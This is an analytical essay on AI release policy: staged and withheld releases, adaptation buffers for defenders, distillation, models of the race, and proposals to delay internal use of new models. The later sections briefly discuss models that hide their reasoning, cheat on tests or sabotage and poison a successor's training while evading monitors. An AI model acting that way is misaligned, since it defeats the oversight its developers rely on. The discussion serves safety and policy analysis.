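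Another objection is that a company can't always undo a release. Mowshowitz distinguishes between models that people reach through a company's servers and open-weight models. A company can switch off the first kind, as Anthropic did when export controls led it to cut off all users of Fable 5, but it can't recall open-weight models. Staged release can also fail by accident. In 2022, Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion only through a hosted service, but the weights leaked 12 days later.

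Switching a model off only prevents further harm. It can't recover stolen data or contain a pathogen that someone has already made. Learning from public use is a bad plan for dangers like these, because the first incident could be a catastrophe. OpenAI partly accepts this in its 2025 post, which says that when a model's risks outweigh its benefits, the company may limit access to trusted users or release only tools that the AI has developed.

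### Using the delay as an adaptation buffer

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, proposes preparing for dangerous AI abilities before they spread. Any given level of AI ability gets much cheaper after the first company reaches it, so trying to keep a dangerous ability from criminals forever would require ever more intrusive controls and would probably fail. But society gets a limited period in which it knows what criminals will soon be able to do. Toner calls this period an "adaptation buffer".

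Governments and companies could use the buffer to train power grid operators, build better defensive software and plan for recovery from large attacks. They could also defend against biological weapons by screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment and improving disease monitoring. Toner suggests lengthening the buffer by delaying the spread of the ability for a while or by forecasting it earlier.

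Her buffer lasts until the ability is widely available. AI Frontiers applied the idea to an earlier period, between when a company discovers an ability internally and when it releases it to the public. Defenders would have about six to eight months before anyone can download an equivalent model, counting the internal lead of two to four months and the roughly four months that open-weight models take to catch up. They lose part of that time if the company keeps its discovery secret, as Anthropic did at first with Mythos Preview.

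Project Glasswing, the limited release of Mythos Preview, shows that holding back a wider release can give defenders time to find serious software flaws, but that they may be slow to fix them. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, reports that the company had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects. Outside security firms and Anthropic staff checked 1,752 of the flaws that Mythos had rated serious and found that about 91% were real. But of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, only 75 had a fix.

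Anthropic expected more fixes soon, because the usual 90-day deadline had not passed. It also admitted that many maintainers were overloaded, and some had asked it to report flaws more slowly. Fixing flaws had become harder than finding them, and Anthropic later shifted its support towards fixing them and distributing the fixes. Companies using the weaker, publicly available Opus 4.7 patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, largely because they were repairing their own code. A public model can evidently also help defenders who have the staff to act on what it finds.

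Giving defenders early access to models may not be enough. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), which argues for doing so, warns that defenders often adopt new tools more slowly than attackers do. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) says that even a much stronger defensive model might not help in fields where attacking is far easier than defending. Toner doubts that buffers would be enough if several new threats arrived within a few years. She also limits the proposal to misuse by people, because society has little experience of adapting to machines that escape human control.

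Someone also has to decide who gets early access. Anthropic chose its own partners, who had reason to stay on good terms with it. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, a 2021 study by Stanford researchers, proposed that a neutral "staged release board" make this choice. Testers could then criticise a model without fearing that its developer would shut them out of the next one. The board could also give access to organisations that a company might overlook, such as small hospitals and local water utilities.

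A buffer benefits the wider public mainly by protecting people with very little effort on their part. Someone who installs a browser update is safer because Mozilla tested Mythos, even if they have never heard of the model. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) divides adaptation into avoiding harmful uses, defending against them and remedying the damage, and argues that enough of it won't happen by default. When the danger is a flaw in shared software, specialists can do much of this work for everyone else.

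They can do much less about harms that nobody has predicted. Fifty security teams testing Mythos would not have discovered how teenagers would use it for homework or how office workers would leak documents to it. A buffer also gives voters no experience of the model and no say in how its developer uses it. The case for releasing models in steps is therefore strongest for ordinary uses, where mistakes are common but survivable, and the case for a buffer is strongest for hacking and biology. Anthropic later combined the two by releasing Fable 5 with those fields blocked.

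## Judging whether public releases speed up the race

Public releases have probably sped up rival AI companies, usually by months rather than years, though an announcement alone would have had some of the same effect. A release can help or push a rival by proving that an approach works. It also brings in revenue and investment, which pay for the next model. It leads the rival's customers and shareholders to ask why the company has nothing similar, and it lets anyone with an account collect the model's answers and train another model on them. Nobody has shown that these effects together outweigh what society gains by adapting to the models it can use.

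### ChatGPT and the Claude that came before it

OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Three weeks later, the New York Times reported that Google's management had declared a "code red". Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023. An advertisement for Bard then turned out to contain a factual mistake, and Google's parent company lost about $100 billion of market value in a day. Google opened Bard to the public on 21 March.

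Google already knew that chatbots worked before ChatGPT came out. Its researchers had invented the transformer, the design behind ChatGPT, in 2017, and it had demonstrated a conversational model called LaMDA in May 2021. Pressure from customers and shareholders better explains why Google hurried to release its own chatbot. Without ChatGPT, Google would probably still have released one, but later and more cautiously. It is much less clear that ChatGPT sped up Google's research, since Google had been training large language models all along.

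The effect of releases on investment is also easy to overstate. Microsoft announced a multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI less than eight weeks after ChatGPT's launch, but the press had reported in October, before the launch, that the companies were in talks. Revenue depends more directly on release, because a company can't sell access to a model it keeps to itself. Even so, Safe Superintelligence has raised billions of dollars without selling anything.

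Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic held back a similar model. According to its *Core views on AI safety* (2023), the company trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and chose to use it for safety research rather than release it. It said it did not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities, and that it tried to be thoughtful even about demonstrations. It began releasing Claude in early 2023, once the gap between Claude and the best public models had shrunk.

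Together, the two cases are the best evidence that releases speed up rivals. Anthropic kept a model about as capable as ChatGPT internal, and no visible rush followed. OpenAI released ChatGPT half a year later, and Google reacted within weeks. The comparison is imperfect because Anthropic was little known in 2022, and its chatbot might have attracted far less attention. The cases also show that one company can achieve little by holding back, since Anthropic's restraint delayed the chatbot boom by about six months at most.

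### From o1 to DeepSeek's R1

OpenAI released a preview of o1 on 12 September 2024. 130 days later, DeepSeek released R1, which matched o1 on several mathematics and coding tests. OpenAI had published charts showing that o1 improved with more reinforcement learning and with more time to think, but it did not publish the training method and hid the model's raw reasoning from users. Rivals therefore learned that the approach worked without learning much about how to copy it.

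That was useful to DeepSeek, but in February 2024 the company had already described the reinforcement learning algorithm it later used to train R1. It would probably have built a reasoning model without o1, perhaps some months later. DeepSeek would have learned nearly as much from the charts if OpenAI had published them and kept the model internal.

R1 then put pressure on American companies. According to Just Security, many people called it a "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that shocked the United States in 1957. Sam Altman said that OpenAI would bring some releases forward, but that is weak evidence that it did. The company's next reasoning model, o3-mini, came out 11 days after R1, though OpenAI had already promised it for about the end of January.

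### The September 2026 advisory on distillation

Distillation gives rivals a more direct benefit. On 8 September 2026, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale since late 2024. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* reports that the agencies called this "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' AI strategy. The agencies also said Moonshot AI had used 18 American models, including Fable 5, and DeepSeek had used a dozen for R1 and another model.

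The list for DeepSeek includes Grok 4, which can't have been used to build the original R1 because xAI released it about half a year after R1. But the broader accusation doesn't depend on that case. Just Security notes that Anthropic had said in February that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude.

How much time this saved is disputed. A US official told Reuters that Washington saw distillation as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several (Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026)). Computing power still matters a great deal, and chip limits delayed DeepSeek's V4 (Uren's *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks* (2026)). Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has argued that distilled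 abilities may not last as American companies get better at detecting the practice (Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026)).

If Anthropic had never released Fable 5, Moonshot could still have trained on the best model left on sale. Withholding one model therefore sets a distiller back only by the gap between that model and the next best. Distillers would lose much more if every leading company stopped releasing its best models, since outsiders can't distil a model they can't use. Distillation also mainly helps followers catch up with the public frontier, and does much less for a company already there.

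### A model of the race

The cases show that rivals respond to releases but not whether the response makes a disaster more likely. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a mathematical model of that question. Several teams compete to build a transformative AI, and each can go faster by taking fewer precautions. The model has these parts:

- **Capability** is a team's skill, a random number between 0 and a maximum, μ. When μ is large, skill matters more than cutting corners.
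- **Safety effort**, s, runs from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus s, and the highest score wins.
- The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
- **Enmity**, e, measures how much a team minds losing. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

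Armstrong and colleagues then compare three states of information. Teams may know nobody's capability, not even their own; only their own; or everyone's. Each team chooses the safety effort that serves it best, given how the others behave. With two teams, the winner's safety effort is as follows, up to a maximum of 1:

- no information: s = μ / 2e
- private information: s = the winner's capability / (1 + e)
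- public information: s = the winner's lead in capability / e

Suppose enmity is 1, μ is 2, and the teams have capabilities of 1.6 and 1.4. With private information, the stronger team chooses a safety effort of 1.6 / 2 = 0.8, so the risk of disaster is 20%. It can be this careful because it knows there is an 80% chance that its rival is weaker.

With public information, the stronger team knows that its rival is just behind and could reach a score of 1.4 by dropping every precaution. To stay ahead, the leader has to cut its safety effort to 0.2, which raises the risk of disaster to 80%. But if the capabilities were 1.8 and 0.4, the leader would see that its rival couldn't catch up and would take full precautions. With private information, it would have run a 10% risk of disaster.

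Public information therefore makes close races more dangerous and lopsided ones safer. The table gives the average risk of disaster over all possible pairs of teams, calculated from the paper's formulas.

| Enmity | μ | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

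The paper's summary says that danger increases as teams know more about each other, but the paper acknowledges that the last row is an exception. When skill matters less and losing is more bearable, a modest lead is enough to let the leader be more cautious. With private information, even the strongest possible team would run a one-in-three risk.

The column for no information has little practical use here, because AI companies test their own models and know roughly how good they are. The choice between releasing and withholding a model is closer to the choice between public and private information, but it isn't the same, because a release shows rivals only the company's best public model, which may be months behind its best internal one.

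### What changes when a small lead doesn't guarantee victory

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the team with the highest score always wins, however small its lead. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, drop that assumption. In their version, two states compete, and a state's chance of winning depends on both scores and on a number m, the race's "decisiveness":

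chance that A wins = e^(m × A's score) / (e^(m × A's score) + e^(m × B's score))

Here e is the mathematical constant of about 2.718, not enmity. If A leads by 0.2, it wins 55% of the time when m is 1, 77% when m is 6, and 98% when m is 20. As m grows without limit, the model approaches Armstrong's.

A simulation with enmity of 0.9 and μ of 1.44 qualifies the earlier result. Public information was riskier than private information only when m was above about 6, and was safer below that. As m falls, cutting corners does less to improve a competitor's chances, so two close rivals quickly restore their precautions. With private information, much of the danger comes from weak competitors gambling, and they respond more slowly.

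Nobody has measured m for the AI race. It looks fairly low in the market for AI products, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have each held the public lead or come close to it without excluding the others. It could rise much higher if the first company to automate AI research gained a permanent lead. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect races to become more decisive as they near the end, so publicity that was safe in 2023 may become riskier.

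They illustrate the model with four historical cases.

| What rivals knew | Small gap | Large gap, real or supposed |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities were secret | South Africa's nuclear programme: low risk | The missile race of the 1950s: high risk |
| Capabilities were public | The space race: high risk | Most countries under the nuclear non-proliferation treaty: low risk |

Sputnik supports the worry that public releases speed up the race. President Eisenhower had given the American satellite programme low priority until the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, and the United States had a satellite in orbit four months later. But the model's creators chose these cases, so they illustrate the model without testing it.

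*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), whose title states its finding, is also some evidence against the idea that a large, visible gap calms a race. People who learn they are losing may gamble when the theory predicts they will give up.

### How secrecy feeds a race

The missile race shows what can happen when rivals have to guess. In 1957, Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The US Air Force believed the Soviet Union would have hundreds by 1959, and the United States hurried to build its own. In 1961, the United States learned that it had 40 missiles to the Soviet Union's four. By 1965, the United States had more than 1,000. Fear of a hidden rival also drove the first nuclear weapons programme. Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known Germany would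 fail to build one.

The Soviet Union made large claims about its missiles that nobody could check. An AI company does something similar when it hints at an extraordinary internal model without publishing scores, and its rivals may well assume the worst. Accurate disclosure could calm them if the true gap is smaller than they fear or too large to close, but it could push them to race harder if it shows that the companies are nearly level.

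Secrecy also makes the race harder to stop. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) models firms that would each stop if their rivals did. When they can't monitor one another well, they get stuck in a war of attrition, each waiting for the others to stop first. Outsiders can't help break the deadlock if they don't know how advanced the models are. Racing also encourages secrecy, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that this secrecy makes public debate about the risks harder. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) adds that when one country races, its opponents become more likely to race too.

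Anthropic kept the early Claude quiet in 2022 without causing panic, but that was easier when few people were watching. By 2026, competitors could hear about an internal result well before the public did. OpenAI began its Navier–Stokes effort after hearing rumours, when there was no release or announcement to react to. Withholding a model from the public therefore doesn't necessarily keep rivals from learning about it, and may leave voters and officials as the only people who don't know.

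### When a safety warning speeds up a rival

A company that announces a dangerous ability to warn people also reveals that it has made progress. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models this dilemma. In the model, one company finds evidence of a hazard and decides whether to publish it. If it does, defenders can protect themselves, but a rival may conclude that it is falling behind and speed up. Companies with the most valuable leads have the most to lose by publishing, so they stay silent more often.

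In Ding's worked example, a company gets a moderate reward for publishing a warning, and its rival speeds up after 61% of warnings. If the company can also warn defenders confidentially, the rival speeds up after 8% of public warnings, and the reduction in accident risk is more than six times as large. The inputs are invented, so only the direction of the result matters. The result supports telling defenders and officials privately when a warning doesn't need a wide audience.

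In this model, if a company warns people only to prevent an accident that would hurt it too, its voluntary warnings always reduce accident risk, even though they provoke rivals. This no longer holds if the company also gains enough publicity or other rewards from warning. When Altman accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing" over Mythos Preview, he was in effect saying that it wanted such rewards. OpenAI expanded its cybersecurity access programme soon after the announcement, but the programme had existed since February. Ding concludes that public records can't show whether Anthropic's warning changed OpenAI's release schedule.

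### Which effects need public access

| Effect on rivals | What sets it off | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| They learn that an approach works | An announcement, or even a rumour | Good that rivals react; weak on the time saved |
| The developer can spend more on the next model | Investment needs only a promise; revenue needs paying customers | Good for revenue; mixed for investment |
| Shareholders demand a response | An announcement can be enough | Good for Google in 2023 |
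| Customers demand a similar product | Public access | Good for the date of Google's launch; weak for the pace of its research |
| They train on the model's answers | Access, including fraudulent access | Strong that it happens; disputed how much it helps |

A company that announces a powerful model but withholds it still shows rivals what is possible. Withholding the model avoids most of the distillation and some of the pressure from customers, but it gives the public almost no practical experience of the model. The developer can also still use the model to speed up its own research. Dwarkesh Patel thinks that compulsory release would calm the race.

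The evidence does not show that the harm from speeding up the race outweighs the benefit of helping society adapt. For ordinary uses, it slightly favours the opposite conclusion, because schools and employers clearly changed their behaviour after ChatGPT, while much of what rivals did would probably have happened within months anyway. The case for release is weaker for hacking and biology, where a release could help a rival copy a dangerous ability and defenders can prepare without a public release.

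Part of the difficulty is that slowing rivals and delaying public access are not equally valuable. Suppose that withholding a model slows rivals by one month but delays public access by three. The next, more dangerous model then arrives a month later, but the public has had two months' less experience with the current one. That trade is worthwhile if specialists need the extra month to repair software, but not if the main problem is that legislators don't yet believe what AI can do.

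Better evidence exists inside the companies. As Ding suggests, an investigator could compare a rival's actions after an announcement with the computing and release schedules the rival made beforehand. Evaluators embedded at two competing companies could make that comparison without publishing either company's plans.

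## Deciding whether to require public release before internal use

On 30 November 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a law requiring companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger new model to help build later ones. Two days later, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel proposed amending it so that the model would have to be in public use for at least 90 days first. Patel's rule would give voters and legislators a much better view of AI progress. But it would be a poor test of whether a model is safe to use in AI research, and it would reward companies for rushing their safeguards.

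### Amodei's waiting period

In September, Amodei had called for slower progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). His main worry in the sequel is recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better models, which then help build even better ones. Companies already use models for mundane parts of this work, such as writing code to filter data. At the other extreme, a model could build its successor without any human intervention or understanding. Amodei thinks this may soon be possible and that no company should do it.

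The waiting period is meant to fall between those extremes. *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) quotes the proposal, which covers any frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" and lets a government agency lengthen the wait substantially.

Anthropic is trying a much shorter version. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, staff won't use it for research on making future models more capable, though they can still use it for safety and security work (Parekh, 2026, *Dario's ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*). Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days absurdly short. If AI reached a critical level after six more generations of Claude, as Häggström supposes, the waits would total only 84 days.

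Longer waits would not slow progress very much either, because researchers would keep working with a slightly older model. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. Lifland expects a wait of 60 to 90 days to delay AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. The two estimates agree partly because both come from the AI Futures Project's forecasting model. Lifland assumed that the wait would apply to every small improvement, which is stricter than Amodei's wording.

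### Two models on a calendar

Under Patel's proposal, a company could not use a model to build its successor until the public had used the model for 90 days. The company would not have to release every model it trains, and it could take the time it needed to build safeguards. The public version could refuse to do advanced AI research. In Patel's example, Anthropic could use Mythos for AI research only if Fable was also publicly available.

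Suppose a company finishes training a model called Wren on 1 January 2027 and its successor, Heron, on 1 July. The company needs two months to prepare each model for sale.

| Event in 2027 | Amodei's wait, set at 90 days | Patel's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Wren finishes training | 1 January | 1 January |
| Wren goes on sale | 1 March, or never | 1 March |
| Staff can start using Wren to help build Heron | 1 April | 30 May |
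| Heron finishes training | 1 July | 1 July, or probably later |
| Heron goes on sale | 1 September, or never | 1 September |
| Staff can start using Heron to help build the next model | 29 September | 30 November |

Staff could use Wren to work on Heron for three months under Amodei's wait but only one month under Patel's rule. Until Wren became available to them, they would have to use an older model.

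The rules differ most for a company that sells nothing, such as Safe Superintelligence. It could observe Amodei's waiting period and still keep every model internal permanently. Under Patel's rule, it would have to release a model before using it to build the next one.

Patel's rule doesn't ban all internal use. From January, staff could use Wren to write office software, or they could test how well it hacks. The rule would therefore not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, which happened during a test.

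In this example, research with each new model starts about five months after the model finishes training. Extending the two delay estimates to a five-month wait gives a delay of very roughly eight to ten months, though neither analysis modelled Patel's rule.

### Will the gap widen by default?

Patel wants to require public release because he expects the leading companies to stop selling anything close to their best models. He thinks each release will take more work and carry more political risk, while sales will matter less to a company that expects to earn far more by reaching superintelligence first.

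Patel cites a leaked investor letter from Situational Awareness, the fund Aschenbrenner founded, as evidence that sales are losing importance. *Dwarkesh on public model release* (AdamYedidia, 2026) reproduces the passage. The fund estimates that Anthropic itself accounts for about a third of all Claude use, up from less than 10% in the first half of 2026, and that more than 70% of Anthropic's computing goes to training, experiments and its own use of Claude.

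The second figure is weak support for the forecast, because training and experiments also produce the models that Anthropic sells, and revenue from those sales helps pay for the computing. Anthropic also became a listed company in November, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) describes pressure from investors to release new models.

Up to November, the available scores supported only half of Patel's forecast. The lag had stayed at about two to three months, but each month of it meant a bigger difference in ability than before. That trend could continue. After METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that AI would probably be able to take over AI research entirely during 2027.

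The lag may now grow because Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. If its internal models kept gaining 3.5 points a month on its capability index, three months without a release would widen the gap between its internal and public models from about 7 points to more than 17. Patel's rule would forbid staff from using a new model for capability research while the public waited for better filters, but Anthropic's current policy would allow it after 14 days.

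But Anthropic doesn't seem to have lost interest in its customers in order to race in private. It has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, pushed back the full internal deployment of another, and is moving more than 100 staff from its model-building teams to safety and security work (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). The pause is good evidence that releasing models has become harder, but not that companies no longer want to release them.

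### Too dangerous for the public, too dangerous for research

Patel's main safety argument is that a company shouldn't trust a model to build its successor if it doesn't trust the model with the public. A flawed successor could do everything the current model can do and more. He adds that the problems a company has to solve before a public release are a subset of those it has to solve before using the model for AI research. If the company's monitors can't catch the model helping someone make a bioweapon, the company can't rely on them to catch a group of AI agents poisoning the next model's training data.

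This argument is convincing for models that misbehave on their own. A model that hides its reasoning or cheats on tests endangers customers, but it could do more damage with access to the company's training code.

The case for requiring public release first is much less convincing when the danger comes from people misusing the model. Suppose a model faithfully does whatever its user asks. Without filters, it would be far too dangerous to sell, because some users would ask for help with a pathogen. But a few hundred vetted employees could still use it fairly safely to speed up a training run. Better filters would make it safer for the public but would barely help the research. This was roughly Anthropic's position with Mythos Preview.

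Conversely, a model with excellent biology filters could behave well in every customer's chat and still sabotage its successor's training. The safeguards needed for public release and for internal use overlap, mainly in monitoring and in training models to be honest, but each set includes measures the other lacks. A company that can't monitor its customers' use probably can't detect sabotage either, but one that can monitor customers may still miss sabotage, which is harder to detect.

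AdamYedidia, whom the essay largely persuaded, also doubts that a release without trouble would show that a model is safe for AI research. One of Patel's exemptions strengthens this doubt, because it lets the public version refuse to do advanced AI research, and customers would then never see how the model behaves when it does that work. They could still find rare faults that a company's own tests would miss, including some that matter for research.

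### Would release wake up the public and governments?

Patel also expects public release to alert people to what AI can do. The response of schools and employers to ChatGPT supports this, but the argument is weaker for governments, since officials acted on Mythos Preview without a public release.

Ninety days is too short for most legislatures to pass a law, but an agency could act in that time. If the agency in Amodei's proposal could extend the wait whenever users found a serious problem, the public's experience would affect what the company was allowed to do next. Combining the two proposals this way would be better than adopting Patel's rule alone.

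The bigger difficulty is that the public version might not show everything the model can do. Fable 5 blocks high-risk work in biology and computer security, and Patel would let companies block AI research too. Someone who asked such a model to attack a test network would get a refusal, and might conclude that AI can't do it. The public would then judge the model's writing and ordinary programming accurately but misjudge the abilities that most affect national security and the pace of progress.

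A company could weaken the public version further by limiting how long it reasons or charging so much that few people try it. Legislators could prevent the worst of this with three conditions:

- The public version has to match the internal one on a set of tests outside the blocked fields.
- The company publishes a list of what it has blocked and an overall score for the unblocked model in each of those fields.
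- The 90 days count only while ordinary customers can use the model at a price and speed similar to those of the company's other products.

The second condition would inform people about dangerous abilities without giving them access. It is a disclosure rule, and a government could impose it without requiring any release.

### Keeping the strongest models inside

Some people who spoke to Mills would instead keep the most capable models within the leading companies. Outsiders would benefit from the models through narrower products for business, science and mathematics. A hospital, for example, might buy a tool that helps design drugs but be unable to use the underlying model for anything else.

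Keeping the strongest models internal would reduce misuse and make them harder to copy. It would also leave the public dependent on the companies for information about the models' general capabilities, and it would not limit how the companies used them. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that the company's responsibility "covers how we use models ourselves, not only what we release". If staff are right that nobody can reliably control the newest models, restricting them to a company's own data centre solves only part of the problem. That fear is a better argument for the other position Mills reports, which is to stop training new models.

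### What could go wrong with compelled release

**Misuse** could increase because Patel's rule rewards speed. Amodei's wait starts when training ends, so a company gains no research time by releasing a model early. Under Patel's rule, each day spent improving filters delays the model's use in research by a day. A company in a close race would be tempted to release the model with filters that were barely good enough, and nobody can undo an attack that gets past them. Having an outside body approve the safeguards before the 90 days began would reduce this risk but also give that body a veto over releases.

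Rivals could use a new model before its developer could use it for research. Patel's wording makes this worse, because it bars a company only from using a model to build that model's successor. OpenAI could buy access to a new Claude model and use it to improve GPT while Anthropic was still waiting. Amodei's wording avoids this by covering all future frontier models. To address the problem, Patel would let the public version refuse to help with AI research, but much of that research is ordinary programming, which a filter can't easily identify as AI work. Refusals would also do little to stop rivals from distilling the model's abilities in other subjects.

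**Foreign developers** might not have to delay internal use. According to Parekh, Amodei notes that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. A delay of eight to ten months could use up most or all of that lead, although chip controls would still hold Chinese developers back. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with Amodei that the United States has other ways to slow China and has room for reasonable precautions. This argument is easier to accept for a delay of four or five months than for one twice as long. Lifland thinks that making AI safe will take many years of slower progress, which would probably require an international agreement.

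**Enforcement** is easy in one respect, because everyone can see when a model goes on sale. Training has no such clear end, so Amodei's wait needs another way to set its starting date. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that a developer send an auditor a hash, a short code computed from a model's exact weights. The wait would start that day, and the auditor could later check that staff were using the registered version.

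The same proposal compares each new version of a model with the last model to complete its wait, so companies that make many small improvements eventually trigger a new waiting period. It also allows early use in an emergency, such as when only a newly repaired model can stop a harmful one.

A hash or a release date doesn't show what employees ask the model to do. An experiment on training a more honest model may also produce a more capable one, so a company could describe much of its capability research as safety work. To check, someone would need to read the company's usage logs and talk to its researchers. Embedded evaluators could do this, and Amodei's plan would require companies to admit them.

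If legislators mainly want to know how far AI has advanced, they have less drastic options than requiring public release. The table compares these options, assuming each is mandatory and covers internal-only models.

| Measure | Who learns what | How soon | What rivals gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compelled release | Anyone can test the model outside the blocked fields, but not see how staff use it | At least 90 days before it helps build its successor, but possibly months after training ends | A model they can use, study and distil |
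| Confidential reports | A few officials get the company's account of the model's abilities, uses and risks | Within two weeks to three months of first internal use, depending on the rules | Almost nothing, unless a report leaks |
| Public summaries | Everyone learns that the model exists and roughly how capable it is, on the company's word | Within weeks of first internal use, if the law sets a deadline | News of the company's progress, which may make them speed up |
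| Embedded evaluators | Evaluators see the model, the records and how staff use it; everyone else sees what the company doesn't redact | During training for the evaluators; weeks or months later for everyone else | Little, unless a published report reveals research methods or someone steals the evaluators' files |
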